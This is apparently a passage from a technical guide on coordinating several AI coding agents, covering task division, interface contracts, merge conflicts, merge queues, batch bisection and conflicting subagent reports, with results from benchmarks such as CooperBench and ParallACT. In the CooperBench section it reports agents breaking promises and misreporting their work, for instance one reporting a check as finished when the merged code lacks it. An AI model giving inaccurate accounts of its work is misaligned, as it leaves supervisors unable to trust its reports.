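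In the price service, the way the program stores and caches prices is the design decision to hide from other agents. If one agent owns every function that touches the price table, it can add a cache without the others needing to know. The agent that writes the bulk update only needs the name of a function that changes a price. The stale price arose because the work was divided by feature, so code from both agents wrote to the table.

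Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, turn the choice of a cut into a calculation. Their system, Co-Coder, builds programs from written specifications. A language model first lists the files the program will need, the functions in each file, and which files use which others. Co-Coder then looks for a division P of the files that keeps this total small:

$$T(P)=W(P)+\alpha\,C(P)$$

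W is the length of the longest chain of work that must happen in sequence. C is the overhead of passing information between agents whose files depend on each other, and α converts that overhead into time.

Suppose a program needs an update function (6 minutes of work), a cache (6 minutes) and an admin page for changing prices (12 minutes). The cache and the page both depend on the update function. Explaining the update function to a separate agent costs 8 minutes if that agent writes the cache, but only 1 minute if it writes the page. With α set at 1, the totals are:

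| Division | W | C | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent writes everything | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| One agent for each file | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| One agent for the update function and cache, another for the page | 18 | 1 | 19 |

Both divisions take 18 minutes of writing, because the page has to wait for the update function. But explaining the work to three agents takes so long that using them is slower than using one. These times are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate in advance.

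Co-Coder also assigns each file that many others depend on to its own agent, which can finish it early. It assigns the top-level files that call many others to a single agent, which writes them late. On ten small projects, Co-Coder's code passed 68.1% of tests, compared with 56.8% when the files were written in sequence, and Co-Coder was 1.81 times as fast. Claude Code's agent teams finished sooner but scored lower than the sequential version.

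The calculation uses a list of dependencies that may be incomplete. Co-Coder infers them from imports and shared names, so it can miss a link through shared data such as the price table.

A main agent may also do all the writing itself. In one run by Lyu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol was allowed to start subagents but used them only to try out the program it was rebuilding, and wrote all the code itself. When the researchers asked for parallel work, it gave the modules to subagents and integrated the results. A developer who wants a particular division should therefore specify it.

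### Agreeing on lines and agreeing on behaviour

Two agents can prevent textual conflicts by agreeing on who edits which lines. It is harder for them to agree on what the code must do, including the arguments a function takes, the values it returns and the rules it follows, and dividing up the lines does little to help them reach that agreement.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that agreed only on which lines to edit. Both had to extend a function that groups items in Jinja2, a Python template library. One agent had to add a "case_sensitive" option, off by default so that "CA" and "ca" end up in the same group. The other had to add an option for descending order. Both options belonged in the function's list of arguments, so independent edits would conflict.

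The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about line numbers and who would edit first. To avoid a conflict, the second agent included both options in its own patch and reported that "case_sensitive" was on by default. Neither agent noticed the mistake, and the task failed. According to Khatua and colleagues, a single message with the exact argument and its default value would have prevented this.

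The agents' instructions may have contributed. They required the agents to prevent merge conflicts and share exact line ranges, but not to agree on defaults or rules, so agents that discussed only line numbers were roughly following their instructions.

### What happens when two agents each add a feature

CooperBench contains 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same version of a library, and each adds one feature in its own copy. They can send each other messages at any time. The researchers then merge the patches and run the tests for both features. Every task is solvable, because the researchers wrote a version of each library in which all the features work together.

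A pair of GPT-5 agents succeeded in 183 tasks (28%), while a single GPT-5 agent adding both features succeeded in 315 (48%). With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair succeeded in 168 tasks (26%) and the single agent in 307 (47%). The pairs succeeded a little more than half as often as the single agents, although each agent in a pair had half the work.

On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If the only added risk were that each extra agent brings another feature that can fail, the two-agent result would predict about 57% for three agents and 47% for four. If every pair of agents had the same independent risk of failure as the first pair, the predictions would be 32% and 10%. The measured rates lie between these predictions, so clashes between agents probably explain part of the decline, but the experiment is too small to estimate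 how much.

Messages between the agents reduced textual conflicts but not other failures. When the researchers combined the patches with Git alone, GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 20% of tasks with messages and 14% without. After further automatic steps to resolve conflicts, both success rates were about 28%. The messages had mostly prevented conflicts that software could repair anyway, and some models used up to a fifth of their steps sending messages.

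An early plan seems to help more than later discussion. Of the runs whose first message contained a plan, 29.4% ended in a conflict, compared with 51.5% of the others. Easier tasks could explain part of this difference, but it was significant in seven of eight difficulty groups. Runs without conflicts also mentioned specific line numbers more often and contained fewer questions per plan. Khatua and colleagues suspect that agents ask more questions once they are already struggling.

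To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

- **Expectation (42%):** an agent knew about its partner's change but wrote its own code as if the change would not exist.
- **Commitment (32%):** an agent did not do what it had promised. One promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported it as finished, but the merged program did not contain it.
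- **Communication (26%):** the agents never established something they both needed to know. One asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no answer.

With only 50 runs, each share has a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points. But in most of these failures the agents had exchanged the relevant information or made an explicit promise, so a better way to send messages would not have been enough to prevent them.

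Successful pairs of agents made commitments that left little to interpret. Some pairs assigned each agent specific line ranges. In others, one agent proposed two complete plans, and its partner only had to choose between them. When pairs successfully divided roles, both agents confirmed the split. Such behaviour was rare, which is a reason for the supervisor to settle these points before the agents start.

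### Writing at the same time or in turn

ParallACT, a benchmark by Mediratta and colleagues, can be used to compare parallel and sequential writing. It has 155 tasks from 11 open-source projects, each with two requirements that a single program can satisfy together. In the 85 contradictory tasks, both requirements need changes to the same code, and mechanically combining two correct solutions fails. In the 70 complementary tasks, the two halves must share an interface, and neither passes the final test without the other.

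One contradictory task concerns a function in Ansible, a tool for managing servers, that checks whether a name is valid. One requirement is to make the rules stricter, for example by rejecting letters outside the English alphabet. The other is to add an option to accept names with dots, such as "foo.bar". Working in parallel, one agent replaced the body of the function and the other added the option to the old body. Each patch passed its own tests, but no combination of the two passed both sets. When the second agent instead started from the first agent's finished code, it added the option to the new rules, and the result passed both sets of tests.

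The researchers tested seven configurations. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. The other six each paired Claude Code or Codex with one of three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and attempted all 155 tasks. The table shows success rates for Opus 4.8 and average success rates for the open-weight configurations. The last column gives Opus 4.8's token use on contradictory tasks, with the single agent set at 1.

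| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight, contradictory | Open-weight, complementary | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requirements | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% | 1.00 |
| Supervisor with two subagents | 58% | 77% | 46% | 59% | 1.58 |
| In turn, one hand-off | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% | 1.18 |
| In turn, two turns each | 50% | 80% | 52% | 70% | 1.88 |
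| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% | 1.17 |
| Parallel, told that another agent exists | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% | 1.14 |
| Parallel, with messages | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% | 1.42 |
| Parallel, with messages at set points | 22% | 71% | 27% | 64% | 1.63 |
| Parallel, with messages and both requirements | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% | 2.74 |

Nearly all of the loss on contradictory tasks came from combining the two agents' patches. When Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel without knowing about each other, agent A's patch passed its own tests in 68% of tasks, agent B's passed in 92%, and at least one of them passed in 98%. Both therefore passed in 68 + 92 − 98 = 62% of tasks, the same as the single agent's success rate, but the combined program worked in only 16%.

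The contrast was starker when each agent had the tests for its own half. Both patches passed alone in 98% of tasks, but the combined program still worked in only 38%, compared with 98% for a single agent with all the tests. The averages for open-weight models were similar, at 32% and 96%.

Taking turns recovered most of the loss while using almost the same number of tokens as parallel work. Opus 4.8's improvement on complementary tasks, from 57% to 77%, could be due to chance, but all six open-weight configurations improved significantly on both kinds of task. Giving each agent a second turn did not improve the results further, and Opus 4.8 used about 60% more tokens on contradictory tasks.

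Writing in turn takes longer than writing in parallel. Two ten-minute parts take twenty minutes instead of ten, though parallel agents still have to merge their work afterwards. With many agents, taking turns on all the code becomes impractical. A supervisor can reduce the delay by having agents take turns only on the code they share and write the rest in parallel.

The order can matter too. The open-weight models solved 60% of contradictory tasks when the agent with requirement A went first, but 46% when it went second. The study does not establish why. In the Ansible task, A rewrites a function and B extends it, so one plausible rule is to put broad rewrites before small additions.

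The supervisor in the second row resembles an ordinary pipeline because it received both requirements and delegated each to a subagent. With Opus 4.8, its results did not differ significantly from the single agent's, but it used more tokens. With the open-weight models, its success rate was 13 to 14 percentage points lower. The supervisor could run its subagents in parallel or one after another, so this row measures the effect of delegation more than the effect of parallel writing.

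### Why messages helped so little

Telling Opus 4.8 agents about each other did not significantly improve their results. Giving each agent its own inbox was the most successful way of exchanging messages, and it raised success on contradictory tasks from 16% to 32%. However, it used 2.23 times as many tokens as a single agent, and the single agent succeeded almost twice as often. Messages gave the open-weight models small but fairly consistent gains, but on contradictory tasks, parallel agents that exchanged messages used roughly 30% to 50% more tokens than those that didn't.

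Timing was part of the problem. The agents had to run a command to read new messages, and they mainly ran it at the start and end of their work. About a third of the messages were never read, and only 21% to 23% reached the recipient before its first edit. But faster delivery may not be enough. In CooperBench, the software inserted each message into the recipient's next step, and pairs of agents still did no better than pairs without messages.

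Agreement did not guarantee compatible code either. In 61% of the contradictory runs where Opus 4.8 agents had reached a concrete agreement, their patches still conflicted. In some runs, both agents wrote the design they had agreed on, and in others, each left the merging to the other.

The most useful agreement was about which agent owned the disputed code. In the last row of the table, each agent could read the other's requirement and knew that both had to hold after the merge. In 85% of the contradictory conversations, the agents then assigned the disputed code to one of them. Those runs succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the others. The share of runs with a textual conflict fell from about two-thirds to less than a fifth.

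In 15% of the conversations, one agent did all the work and the other withdrew. Mediratta and colleagues point out that this cannot work across a large company. It is a good result in a small pipeline, but the supervisor could have achieved it with less computation by starting only one agent.

### When the second agent deletes the first agent's work

Taking turns is also risky because the second agent can undo what the first one did. The researchers counted a hand-off as an overwrite if the receiving agent removed at least half of the lines its predecessor had just added. This happened in 23% of Opus 4.8's hand-offs on contradictory tasks and 5% of those on complementary tasks.

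In sequential runs with an overwrite, the first agent's requirement passed its tests 37% of the time, compared with 73% in runs without one. Both requirements passed in 26% of runs with an overwrite and 55% of those without. The second agent's own success rate hardly changed, so a supervisor that looked only at the latest agent's tests would miss the problem. Overwrites are counted by comparing lines of text, so the count also includes harmless rewrites that keep the first agent's behaviour.

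Access to the edit history made overwriting more common, although the researchers had expected it to discourage agents from reversing each other's changes. The history also made it easier for agents to restore their own old code. When agents took two turns each, one agent restored lines that the other had removed in 39% of runs with the history, compared with 15% without it. The program can alternate between versions this way while each agent treats its own change as a fix.

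The hand-off message probably made such mistakes more likely. It told the second agent that another agent had worked on the files and that it should continue from their current state, but omitted the first requirement.

A supervisor can correct this by giving the second agent the first requirement and its tests, and telling it that both sets of tests must pass. ParallACT did not test this combination. But a single agent with both requirements improved from 62% to 98% on contradictory tasks when it could run the tests, so the tests may well be the most valuable part to hand over.

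### How far the two studies apply

CooperBench and ParallACT both find that a single agent given both requirements usually does better than two agents working in parallel, and that messages between the two agents do not close the gap. Specific agreements about who owns the disputed code are associated with better results than general discussion, although neither study assigned owners at random.

The two studies differ on the quality of the agents' messages. Khatua and colleagues found that many were vague, repetitive or wrong. In ParallACT, 88% of conversations on contradictory tasks and 76% on complementary ones dealt with the code the agents shared. ParallACT used a newer Claude model but also different tasks and instructions, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

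The researchers chose tasks that would conflict, and in CooperBench 77% of the tasks have reference solutions that do. The success rates therefore cannot predict how often parallel agents fail in ordinary work. The tasks are also small. CooperBench's features change an average of 52 lines in 1.4 files, so one agent can easily handle two of them. Neither study shows what happens when a job is too large for one agent, which is when a team has the most reason to use several.

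Most of ParallACT also represents separate clients who have their agents change the same code without consulting each other. A pipeline has an advantage over that setup because its supervisor has all the requirements and can assign ownership of the code before any agent writes. Neither study includes the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which may coordinate better. The absolute rates will probably become outdated sooner than the finding that parallel agents do worse than a single agent, because that finding held in all seven ParallACT configurations.

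### Agreements that software can check

The broken promises in CooperBench suggest that agents should not have to trust each other's reports. *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces free-form messages between agents with written records that ordinary software can act on. In its analysis of teams using free-form messages, about 27% of the tokens went to repeated exploration of the code and 22% to rework after incompatible decisions.

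Before an agent writes a function in AECP, it declares the function's name, arguments and return value in a contract. The software turns the contract into a stub, an empty version of the function, so other agents can write code that calls the function before it exists. When the agent submits the finished function, the software compares it with the contract and rejects any mismatch it can prove. If the contract changes, the agents that use the function cannot finish until they have read the new version.

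Across three sets of tasks in building Python projects from scratch, AECP improved the average share of tests passed by 28.2% over the same kind of team with free messages, and by 10.6% over a single agent. It also took 16.5% less time than the team with free messages. AECP also shows agents earlier findings about the code they are reading, so these gains do not measure the value of contracts alone.

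The software checks code without running it. It could detect the mismatched names, arguments and data formats that caused many of ParallACT's failures on complementary tasks. But it would accept a bulk update that never clears the cache, because the function would have the right name and arguments. Checking rules about behaviour, such as when to clear the cache, requires a test that runs the program.

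Without a contract describing the functions that subagents share, mismatches in their code have to be fixed at the end. In a run that Li and colleagues describe, Kimi Code assigned program files and test files to different subagents without a complete description of those functions. The first test of the combined program produced nine failures, which the main agent then had to sort out.

Agents also need a record of which tasks are finished. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, simulated 32 agents choosing tasks from a shared list. Without coordination, 78% of completed tasks repeated work another agent had already finished. Locks that stopped two agents from doing the same task at once reduced this only to 64%, because an agent could start a finished task again after its lock ended. With both locks and a shared record of finished tasks, repetition fell to zero.

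The simulated agents were simple programs working on abstract tasks, and Sarkar built the coordination tool himself, so the percentages are weak evidence about real coding agents. Locks still fall short for real agents, for the same reason. The record should also describe what each finished task changed, since Xia and colleagues found that this prevented most of the failures in their constructed tasks.

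### A contract for the price service

The supervisor can write a contract for the price service before either agent starts. In this sample, agent A adds the cache and agent B adds the bulk update. The functions "get_price" and "update_price" already exist, and a nightly job calls "update_price" with −1 to take products off sale.

| | Agent A: cache | Agent B: bulk update |
|---|---|---|
| Files it may edit | `prices/store.py` | `prices/bulk.py` (new) |
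| Functions it provides | `get_price(product_id: str) -> int`<br>`update_price(product_id: str, price: int) -> None` | `bulk_update(prices: dict[str, int]) -> None` |
| Rules to preserve | After `update_price` returns, `get_price` returns the new price. `update_price` still accepts −1. | Change prices only by calling `update_price`. If any price is negative, raise `ValueError` before changing anything. |
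| Check it can run alone | Set a price to 100 and read it. Set it to 80 and read it again. The result must be 80. Setting it to −1 must cause no error. | Replace `update_price` with a stand-in that only records calls. Updating two products must produce two calls and leave the database unchanged. A price of −5 must produce `ValueError` and no calls. |

Some terms apply to both agents:

> All prices are in whole cents. Only functions in `prices/store.py` may read or write the price table. Do not edit any other files, including the nightly job and the existing tests. If you need to change this contract, stop and send the supervisor the exact new wording. The supervisor will send the revised contract to both agents, and neither may finish until it has read the new version and rerun its check.

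The two sets of rules fit together because every bulk update goes through "update_price", and agent A guarantees that the next read after each call is correct. Agent B's check changes the database only if B has bypassed "update_price", so it would catch the direct write that caused the stale price.

The contract does not yet cover a read that happens during an update. Such a read could fetch the old price from the database just before the update, then put it in the cache just after the update clears the cached price. If the service handles several requests at once, agent A needs another rule for this case and a check that runs a read and an update at the same time.

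## Merging the changes and testing the whole program

Someone has to combine two agents' patches and run the result to find out whether the agents kept to their contract. A Git merge without conflicts is weak evidence that the program works.

### What Git compares

Git merges two patches by comparing each agent's version of a file with the version both agents started from. If only one agent changed a passage, Git keeps that change, even if the other agent's new code elsewhere relies on the old passage.

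In *Evaluation of Version Control Merge Tools*, Schesch, Featherman and colleagues (2024) sort merges into conflicts, correct merges and incorrect merges. An incorrect merge raises no conflict, but the resulting program fails to build or fails its tests. Suppose a tool handles 100 merges and produces 10 conflicts and 5 incorrect merges. If repairing an incorrect merge takes k times as much work as resolving a conflict, the total work equals resolving 10 + 5k conflicts. Schesch and colleagues expect k to be well above 1, because a conflict comes with a file and a line number, while somebody has to debug an incorrect merge from its symptoms.

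The researchers didn't measure k, although the best choice of tool depends on it. Spork, which merges Java code by its structure, ranked best when k was 1 and second worst when k was about 2. Replacing Git's merge with a tool that reports fewer conflicts may therefore create more work for a pipeline.

Some pipelines have no merge. In the Codex runs that Lyu and colleagues studied, all the subagents edited one shared copy of the program. Git has no separate versions to compare, so it reports no conflicts. The agents' changes can still clash, so the whole program needs the same tests as a merged one.

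### Four kinds of semantic conflict

A semantic conflict arises when one patch changes something that the other relies on. The table shows four kinds in Python. The first example comes from Schesch and colleagues.

| Agent A's change | Agent B's new code | Result after a clean merge |
|---|---|---|
| Renames `mult` to `multiply` | Calls `mult` | An error at the call |
| Adds a required currency argument to `format_price` | Calls `format_price` without a currency | An error at the call |
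| Makes `get_price` return the text "100" instead of the number 100 | Multiplies the price by 3 | The text "100100100", with no error |
| Adds a cache that every price update must clear | Updates prices without clearing the cache | An outdated price, with no error |

In a compiled language such as Java, the first two would stop the build. A Python program starts normally and fails only when it reaches the call, so a test has to run that call to catch the error. A type checker, which compares how code uses a function with the function's definition, can usually find the first three without running the program if the code declares its types. It won't find the fourth, which breaks a rule about behaviour.

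### Counting failures that only the merge causes

When a merged program fails a test, the supervisor needs to know whether one patch was faulty all along or the patches fail only in combination. STALE, the benchmark by Xia and colleagues, has a measure for this. Let Fᵢ be the set of tests that fail with patch i alone, and let F_merged be the set that fail after the merge. The interference count is the number of tests that fail after the merge but with none of the patches alone:

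$$\Delta=\left|F_{\text{merged}}\setminus(F_1\cup\dots\cup F_n)\right|$$

Every version has to run the same tests. Suppose six tests cover behaviour the program had before either patch. T1 to T3 belong to agent A's task, and T4 to T6 belong to agent B's.

| Version | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 | T6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's patch alone | pass | pass | pass | pass | **fail** | pass |
| B's patch alone | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
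| Merged | pass | **fail** | pass | pass | **fail** | pass |

The merged program fails T2 and T5, but T5 already fails with A's patch alone, so the count is 1. If the supervisor ran each patch only on its own task's tests, it would miss that earlier failure and get a count of 2. Xia and colleagues made this mistake at first. After they ran the full set of tests in every condition and discarded the agents' edits to the test files, nearly all the apparent interference disappeared.

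The supervisor can also use the distinction to assign repairs. It can send T5 back to agent A, but T2 needs an agent that can see both patches.

The count measures failing tests, not separate defects, and it misses faults that no test covers. Read literally, the formula also misses some failures that involve new features. The test that exposes the stale price calls the bulk update, which doesn't exist in the version with only A's patch. The test therefore fails on that version and the formula excludes it, even though it passes with only B's patch and fails after the merge. A pipeline should compare such a test's result after the merge only with its results on versions that contain the feature it calls. Xia and colleagues did something similar for their constructed tasks, counting a run if the agent's new function passed alone, merged cleanly and then failed.

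### Why the measured rates differ so much

Xia and colleagues first looked for interference in the history of Django, a large Python project. They took 685 accepted changes and formed 4,262 pairs that edited a common source file, of which 417 passed their checks. Agents then solved the two tasks in each pair separately. One of the 834 runs showed interference, in a single test.

The constructed tasks used 12 existing Django functions, each changed in three ways: a new name, a new required argument or a different return type. Meanwhile GPT-5.5, working from the old version, wrote a new function that had to call the changed one. One such function removes spaces and hyphens from a phone number and then calls "phone2numeric", a name that no longer existed after the merge. Interference occurred in 105 of 108 runs.

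People had already had the chance to make the accepted changes compatible during development and review. In one historical pair, the first change expanded what arguments a function accepted, so the call added by the second change still worked. The researchers also excluded pairs with textual conflicts, which were about 36% of the candidates in one sample batch. In the constructed tasks, by contrast, they broke the function on purpose and required the agent to use it.

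If the grading of the historical pairs followed the formula strictly, it would also have missed any case where one patch broke the other's new feature, so the rate of one in 834 may be too low. The human developers' own patches for these pairs merged without failing any tests, which suggests the true rate in this sample is still small.

Neither rate measures how often interference happens in daily work. That depends mostly on how often one agent changes an interface while another is writing code that uses it. Measuring how often interference happens would require records of parallel work as it stood before anyone reviewed or repaired it. Even a low rate could matter, because ten patches form 45 pairs. If interference occurred in one pair out of 200, and nearly all such pairs failed, the ten patches would have roughly a 20% chance of containing at least one failure, assuming the pairs are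 independent.

On the constructed tasks, it helped a great deal to send the agent a message describing the other patch's finished change. With this message, 89 of the 108 runs succeeded, including all 36 with a changed return type. When the change was a new required argument, the agent sometimes edited the original function too, which caused a textual conflict. The researchers generated each message from a change they knew completely, so the result applies to accurate descriptions of finished work. Messages that agents write while still working may be much less useful.

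### Conflicts between agents' pull requests

Studies of public projects give a better idea of how often agents' changes conflict, but they count only textual conflicts. In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) used Git to merge 107,026 pull requests from agents into their target branches, and 27.7% had a textual conflict. The rate rose from about 10% for the smallest requests, which changed around two lines, to nearly 30% for those of around 25 lines, then levelled off at 32% to 33% for medium-sized requests. It also ranged from about 15% for GitHub's Copilot to 32% for Codex, though the analysis didn't adjust for differences in the work each product did.

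The study covers only requests that were still open or that developers had closed without merging, because Git doesn't record the conflicts that people resolve before a merge. Such requests make up about 15% of the collection it drew on. Requests with conflicts may well be less likely to get merged, so the conflict rate among all requests could be lower.

Conflicts between two unmerged patches matter more to a pipeline's supervisor. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* took one pair of agents' pull requests from each project, both open at the same time, and merged the two. Git reported a conflict in 19.8% of the pairs from the same product and in 41.7% of the pairs from different products. In about 42% of the reported conflicts, one agent had deleted a file that the other had edited, or both had created a file with the same name and different contents. A contract that lists the files each agent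 may edit should prevent most conflicts of these two kinds.

It is too early to conclude that products from different companies work badly together. A later paper, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026), compared mixed pairs with pairs from one product within the same 60 projects. Conflicts occurred in 26 projects for mixed pairs and 17 for pairs from one product, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). All these studies ran the merge but not the merged program, so they couldn't detect any of the four kinds of semantic conflict.

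### Choosing which combinations to test first

Testing only the pairs of patches that edit the same files would save time but miss many textual conflicts. In the sample that Subramanian and colleagues examined, 79 of 167 conflicting pairs had no edited file in common.

The conflicts arose because the agents started from different versions of the program. Suppose agent A starts from Monday's version and edits the price module. Agent B starts from Friday's version and edits only the admin page, but other people changed the price module during the week. B's branch includes their changes, so merging it with A's can cause a conflict in a file that B never edited. The researchers rebuilt 48 of the 79 pairs from a common starting version, and all 48 merged cleanly. They couldn't rebuild the other 31. A supervisor can avoid this problem by starting all the agents from the same version.

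Where the starting versions differ, the supervisor can compare everything that changed on the two branches since they separated. Subramanian and colleagues trained simple models on such information and used them to rank pairs by risk of conflict. Merging the riskiest third found 81% to 83% of the conflicts, and merging the riskiest half found 97%. But a trial merge took a median of 0.02 seconds, so checking all 45 pairs among ten patches would take about one second. The researchers recommend checking every pair when the check is that fast.

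A ranking is more useful when tests take minutes or hours, although nobody has shown that these models can predict semantic conflicts. The supervisor's list of interfaces is a more direct guide. The supervisor should first test combinations in which one patch changes a function, data format or rule that another uses, including patches that handle the same data in different files, such as the cache and the bulk update.

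The supervisor could also delay requests that seem likely to edit the same files. Subramanian and colleagues simulated this with records from 97 projects. The delays removed 92% of the overlaps in the median project, but the work took 65% longer. Doing everything in sequence removed all the overlaps but took 167% longer.

### Testing each change on top of the accepted ones

A merge queue combines patches one at a time and runs all the tests for each one, so ten patches need ten test runs. It applies the first patch to the current program and tests the result. If every test passes, that version becomes the new starting point, and the queue applies the second patch to it. If any test fails, the queue leaves the program as it was and returns the patch.

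In the price example, the queue accepts agent A's cache and then tries agent B's bulk update. An integration test, which checks how parts work together, reveals the stale price, so the queue returns B's patch. The supervisor can send B the failed test, A's finished patch and the current program. B then has an accurate description of a completed change, the kind of information that helped in the experiment by Xia and colleagues.

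The merge queue can catch this failure only if someone has written a test for it. So each interface in the contract needs at least one integration test that uses both sides of it, and each shared rule needs a test that covers every available way to break it. The tester can write these tests from the contract before the code exists, but they can't run until both parts are in the queue.

Test generators can add to this set. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (2023) describes a tool that generates tests for Java programs and compares their results on the starting version, the two changed versions and the merged version. It raised few false alarms but missed many conflicts, so its developers advise against relying on it alone. *Detecção de Conflitos Semânticos com Testes Gerados por LLM* (2025) found that tests written by a language model can also detect some of these conflicts.

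Testing queued patches one at a time can be slow. With a 20-minute test suite, ten patches take 3 hours and 20 minutes. The queues built into GitHub and GitLab shorten this by testing several patches at once, assuming that those ahead will pass. If an earlier patch fails, the later ones must be tested again without it. According to *Improving Merge Pipeline Throughput in Continuous Integration via Pull Request Prioritization* (2025), GitHub and GitLab test a fixed number of patches at a time, while a system called Zuul adjusts the number to the recent success rate.

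*CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Uber's SubmitQueue, which also prepares for failures. Three patches that affect each other have seven possible test runs, because each patch might follow any combination of the earlier ones, and ten patches have 1,023. SubmitQueue predicts which results it will need and lets patches to unrelated parts of the code proceed independently. Recent improvements reduced its use of testing resources by about 53%. Uber has over four thousand engineers, and a pipeline with ten agents is unlikely to need such an elaborate system.

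### Finding the culprit in a failed batch

The supervisor can save more runs by merging several patches and testing them as one batch. If 50 changes pass together, this replaces 50 runs with one, as *Accelerating Continuous Integration with Parallel Batch Testing* (2023) points out. If the batch fails, the supervisor can find the change responsible by bisection, which halves the list of suspects with each run. In this example, the ninth of ten changes causes the failure:

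| Run | Changes included | Result | Remaining suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole batch | 1–10 | fail | 1–10 |
| 1 | 1–5 | pass | 6–10 |
| 2 | 1–7 | pass | 8–10 |
| 3 | 1–8 | pass | 9–10 |
| 4 | 1–9 | fail | 9 |

With n changes, bisection needs at most log₂ n runs, rounded up, which is four for ten changes. The following table compares the options, again with a 20-minute test suite:

| Method for ten changes | Test runs | Machine time |
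|---|---|---|
| One batch that passes | 1 | 20 minutes |
| One batch that fails, then bisection to find one culprit | up to 5 | up to 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Merge queue | 10 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Every pair | 45 | 15 hours |
| Every possible combination | 1,023 | about 14 days |

After removing the change that caused the failure, the supervisor needs one more run to test the other nine together. If each change independently has a 5% chance of causing a failure, a batch of ten passes about 60% of the time and takes roughly three runs on average. At 30%, only about 3% of batches pass and most contain several changes that cause failures, so a queue is the better choice.

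Testing changes in batches can also give results sooner when test machines are scarce. *Risk-Aware Batch Testing for Performance Regression Detection* (2026) simulated the speed tests at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In the simulation, testing every change separately overloaded the machines, so developers would have waited longer than with batches to learn which change caused a slowdown.

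Bisection finds the change at which the failure first appears, which may not be the one to repair. Suppose change 3 adds the cache and change 9 adds the bulk update. Bisection identifies change 9, even though the bulk update works correctly without the cache. To find the change it conflicts with, the supervisor can first confirm that change 9 passes alone, then keep it in place and bisect changes 1 to 8, which takes three more runs. The supervisor can then give both patches to the agent that makes the repair.

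The method is reliable only if the failure persists once it appears and the test always gives the same result for the same code. A test that fails at random can lead the search to the wrong change, so it helps to repeat the last passing run and the first failing one before sending anything back.

When each run is slow, starting with the changes most likely to have caused the failure helps. *Identifying Bug Inducing Commits by Combining Fault Localisation and Code Change Histories* (2025) reports that one step of the search can take several hours for SAP HANA, a large database system. Weighting the search towards the most likely changes reduced the number of steps in 18 of 23 failed batches and increased it in three. *BISCEPTER* (2026) reduced the steps by about 26% on average in three large systems by favouring recent changes. These methods are most useful with long lists of changes, since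 they can save only a run or two for a batch of ten.

### What pairs and queues miss

Testing every pair takes more than four times as many runs as a queue, and it can still miss a failure that occurs only when three changes are combined. Suppose a database allows 10 connections at once, the program already uses 5, and each of three patches opens 2 more. The program needs 9 connections with any two patches, so every pair passes, but it needs 11 with all three and fails. Testing all 120 groups of three among ten patches would take another 40 hours.

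A queue tests the combination the team intends to release, so it can catch this failure when the third patch arrives, as long as a test opens all the connections at once. But it may also reject good patches that depend on each other. If one patch changes the format of a stored price and another updates the code that reads it, each breaks the program on its own and the queue rejects both. The supervisor has to submit such patches as a single entry.

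*BulkPR-Bench* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well queues and agents handle these cases. It contains 581 changes written for 18 real projects, about 32 for each, including conflicts among two or more changes and groups of changes that work only together. In each project, the tests available to the queue or the agent did not detect between 12% and 42% of these conflicts and dependencies, so passing the tests did not guarantee that the changes were safe to merge. None of three simple queues produced a fully valid result in any project.

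Agents that could choose which changes to merge, and in what order, did somewhat better on individual groups of related changes. They were still unreliable over a whole queue, merging an unsafe combination in 226 of 324 runs and nothing in another 59. Only 8 runs delivered the largest safe set. The six models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, so newer ones may do better. Xiong and colleagues deliberately filled the queues with related changes, so the results don't show how often an ordinary queue fails.

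The agents seem to have struggled mainly with finding the relations. They identified 35% to 58% of them, weighted by importance, but respected at least 98% of those they had written down. When the researchers supplied the relations, scores for handling related changes rose by 22 to 50 percentage points. A supervisor that divided the job already knows many of these relations, so it should give the integrator the contract and a list of patches that depend on each other or must go in together.

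A merge queue tests each patch only on top of the ones before it. If the team later removes the third of ten accepted patches, the remaining nine form a program that nobody has tested, so the team has to run the whole test suite again before release.

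## Resolving contradictory reports from subagents

A supervisor may receive one report that a change passes its tests and another that it contains a serious bug. It then has to release the change, return it to the coder or ask someone. It can reach that decision in six steps:

1. Check that both reports concern the same version of the code.
2. Classify the contradiction as a dispute about a fact, about the meaning of a requirement, or about a trade-off between valid goals.
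3. Ask each agent for evidence that someone else can rerun.
4. Run the cheapest test that would separate the claims.
5. Decide, or refer the matter to the person who owns the requirements.
6. Record the decision and tell every agent it affects.

### Checking the version

Suppose the tester reports that the price service returns 80 after a bulk update to 80, while the reviewer reports that it returns 100. Both may be right if the tester ran agent B's patch alone and the reviewer examined the merged program, which is the only version the team will release. Every report should therefore include the Git commit ID of the version examined, so that the supervisor can compare the IDs first.

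The same version can behave differently with different data. For instance, the stale price doesn't appear if the tester starts with an empty cache. A report should also list the starting data, the library versions and the exact command. If any of these differ between two reports, the supervisor asks one agent to repeat its check under the other's conditions, which may resolve the contradiction.

### A fact, a meaning or a trade-off

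To classify a contradiction, the supervisor can ask both agents for an input, what the program returns for that input, and what it should return. If the agents disagree about what the program returns, the dispute is about a fact. If they disagree about what the program should return, the dispute is about the meaning of a requirement. If they agree on both but recommend different changes, the dispute is probably about a trade-off.

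| Class | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
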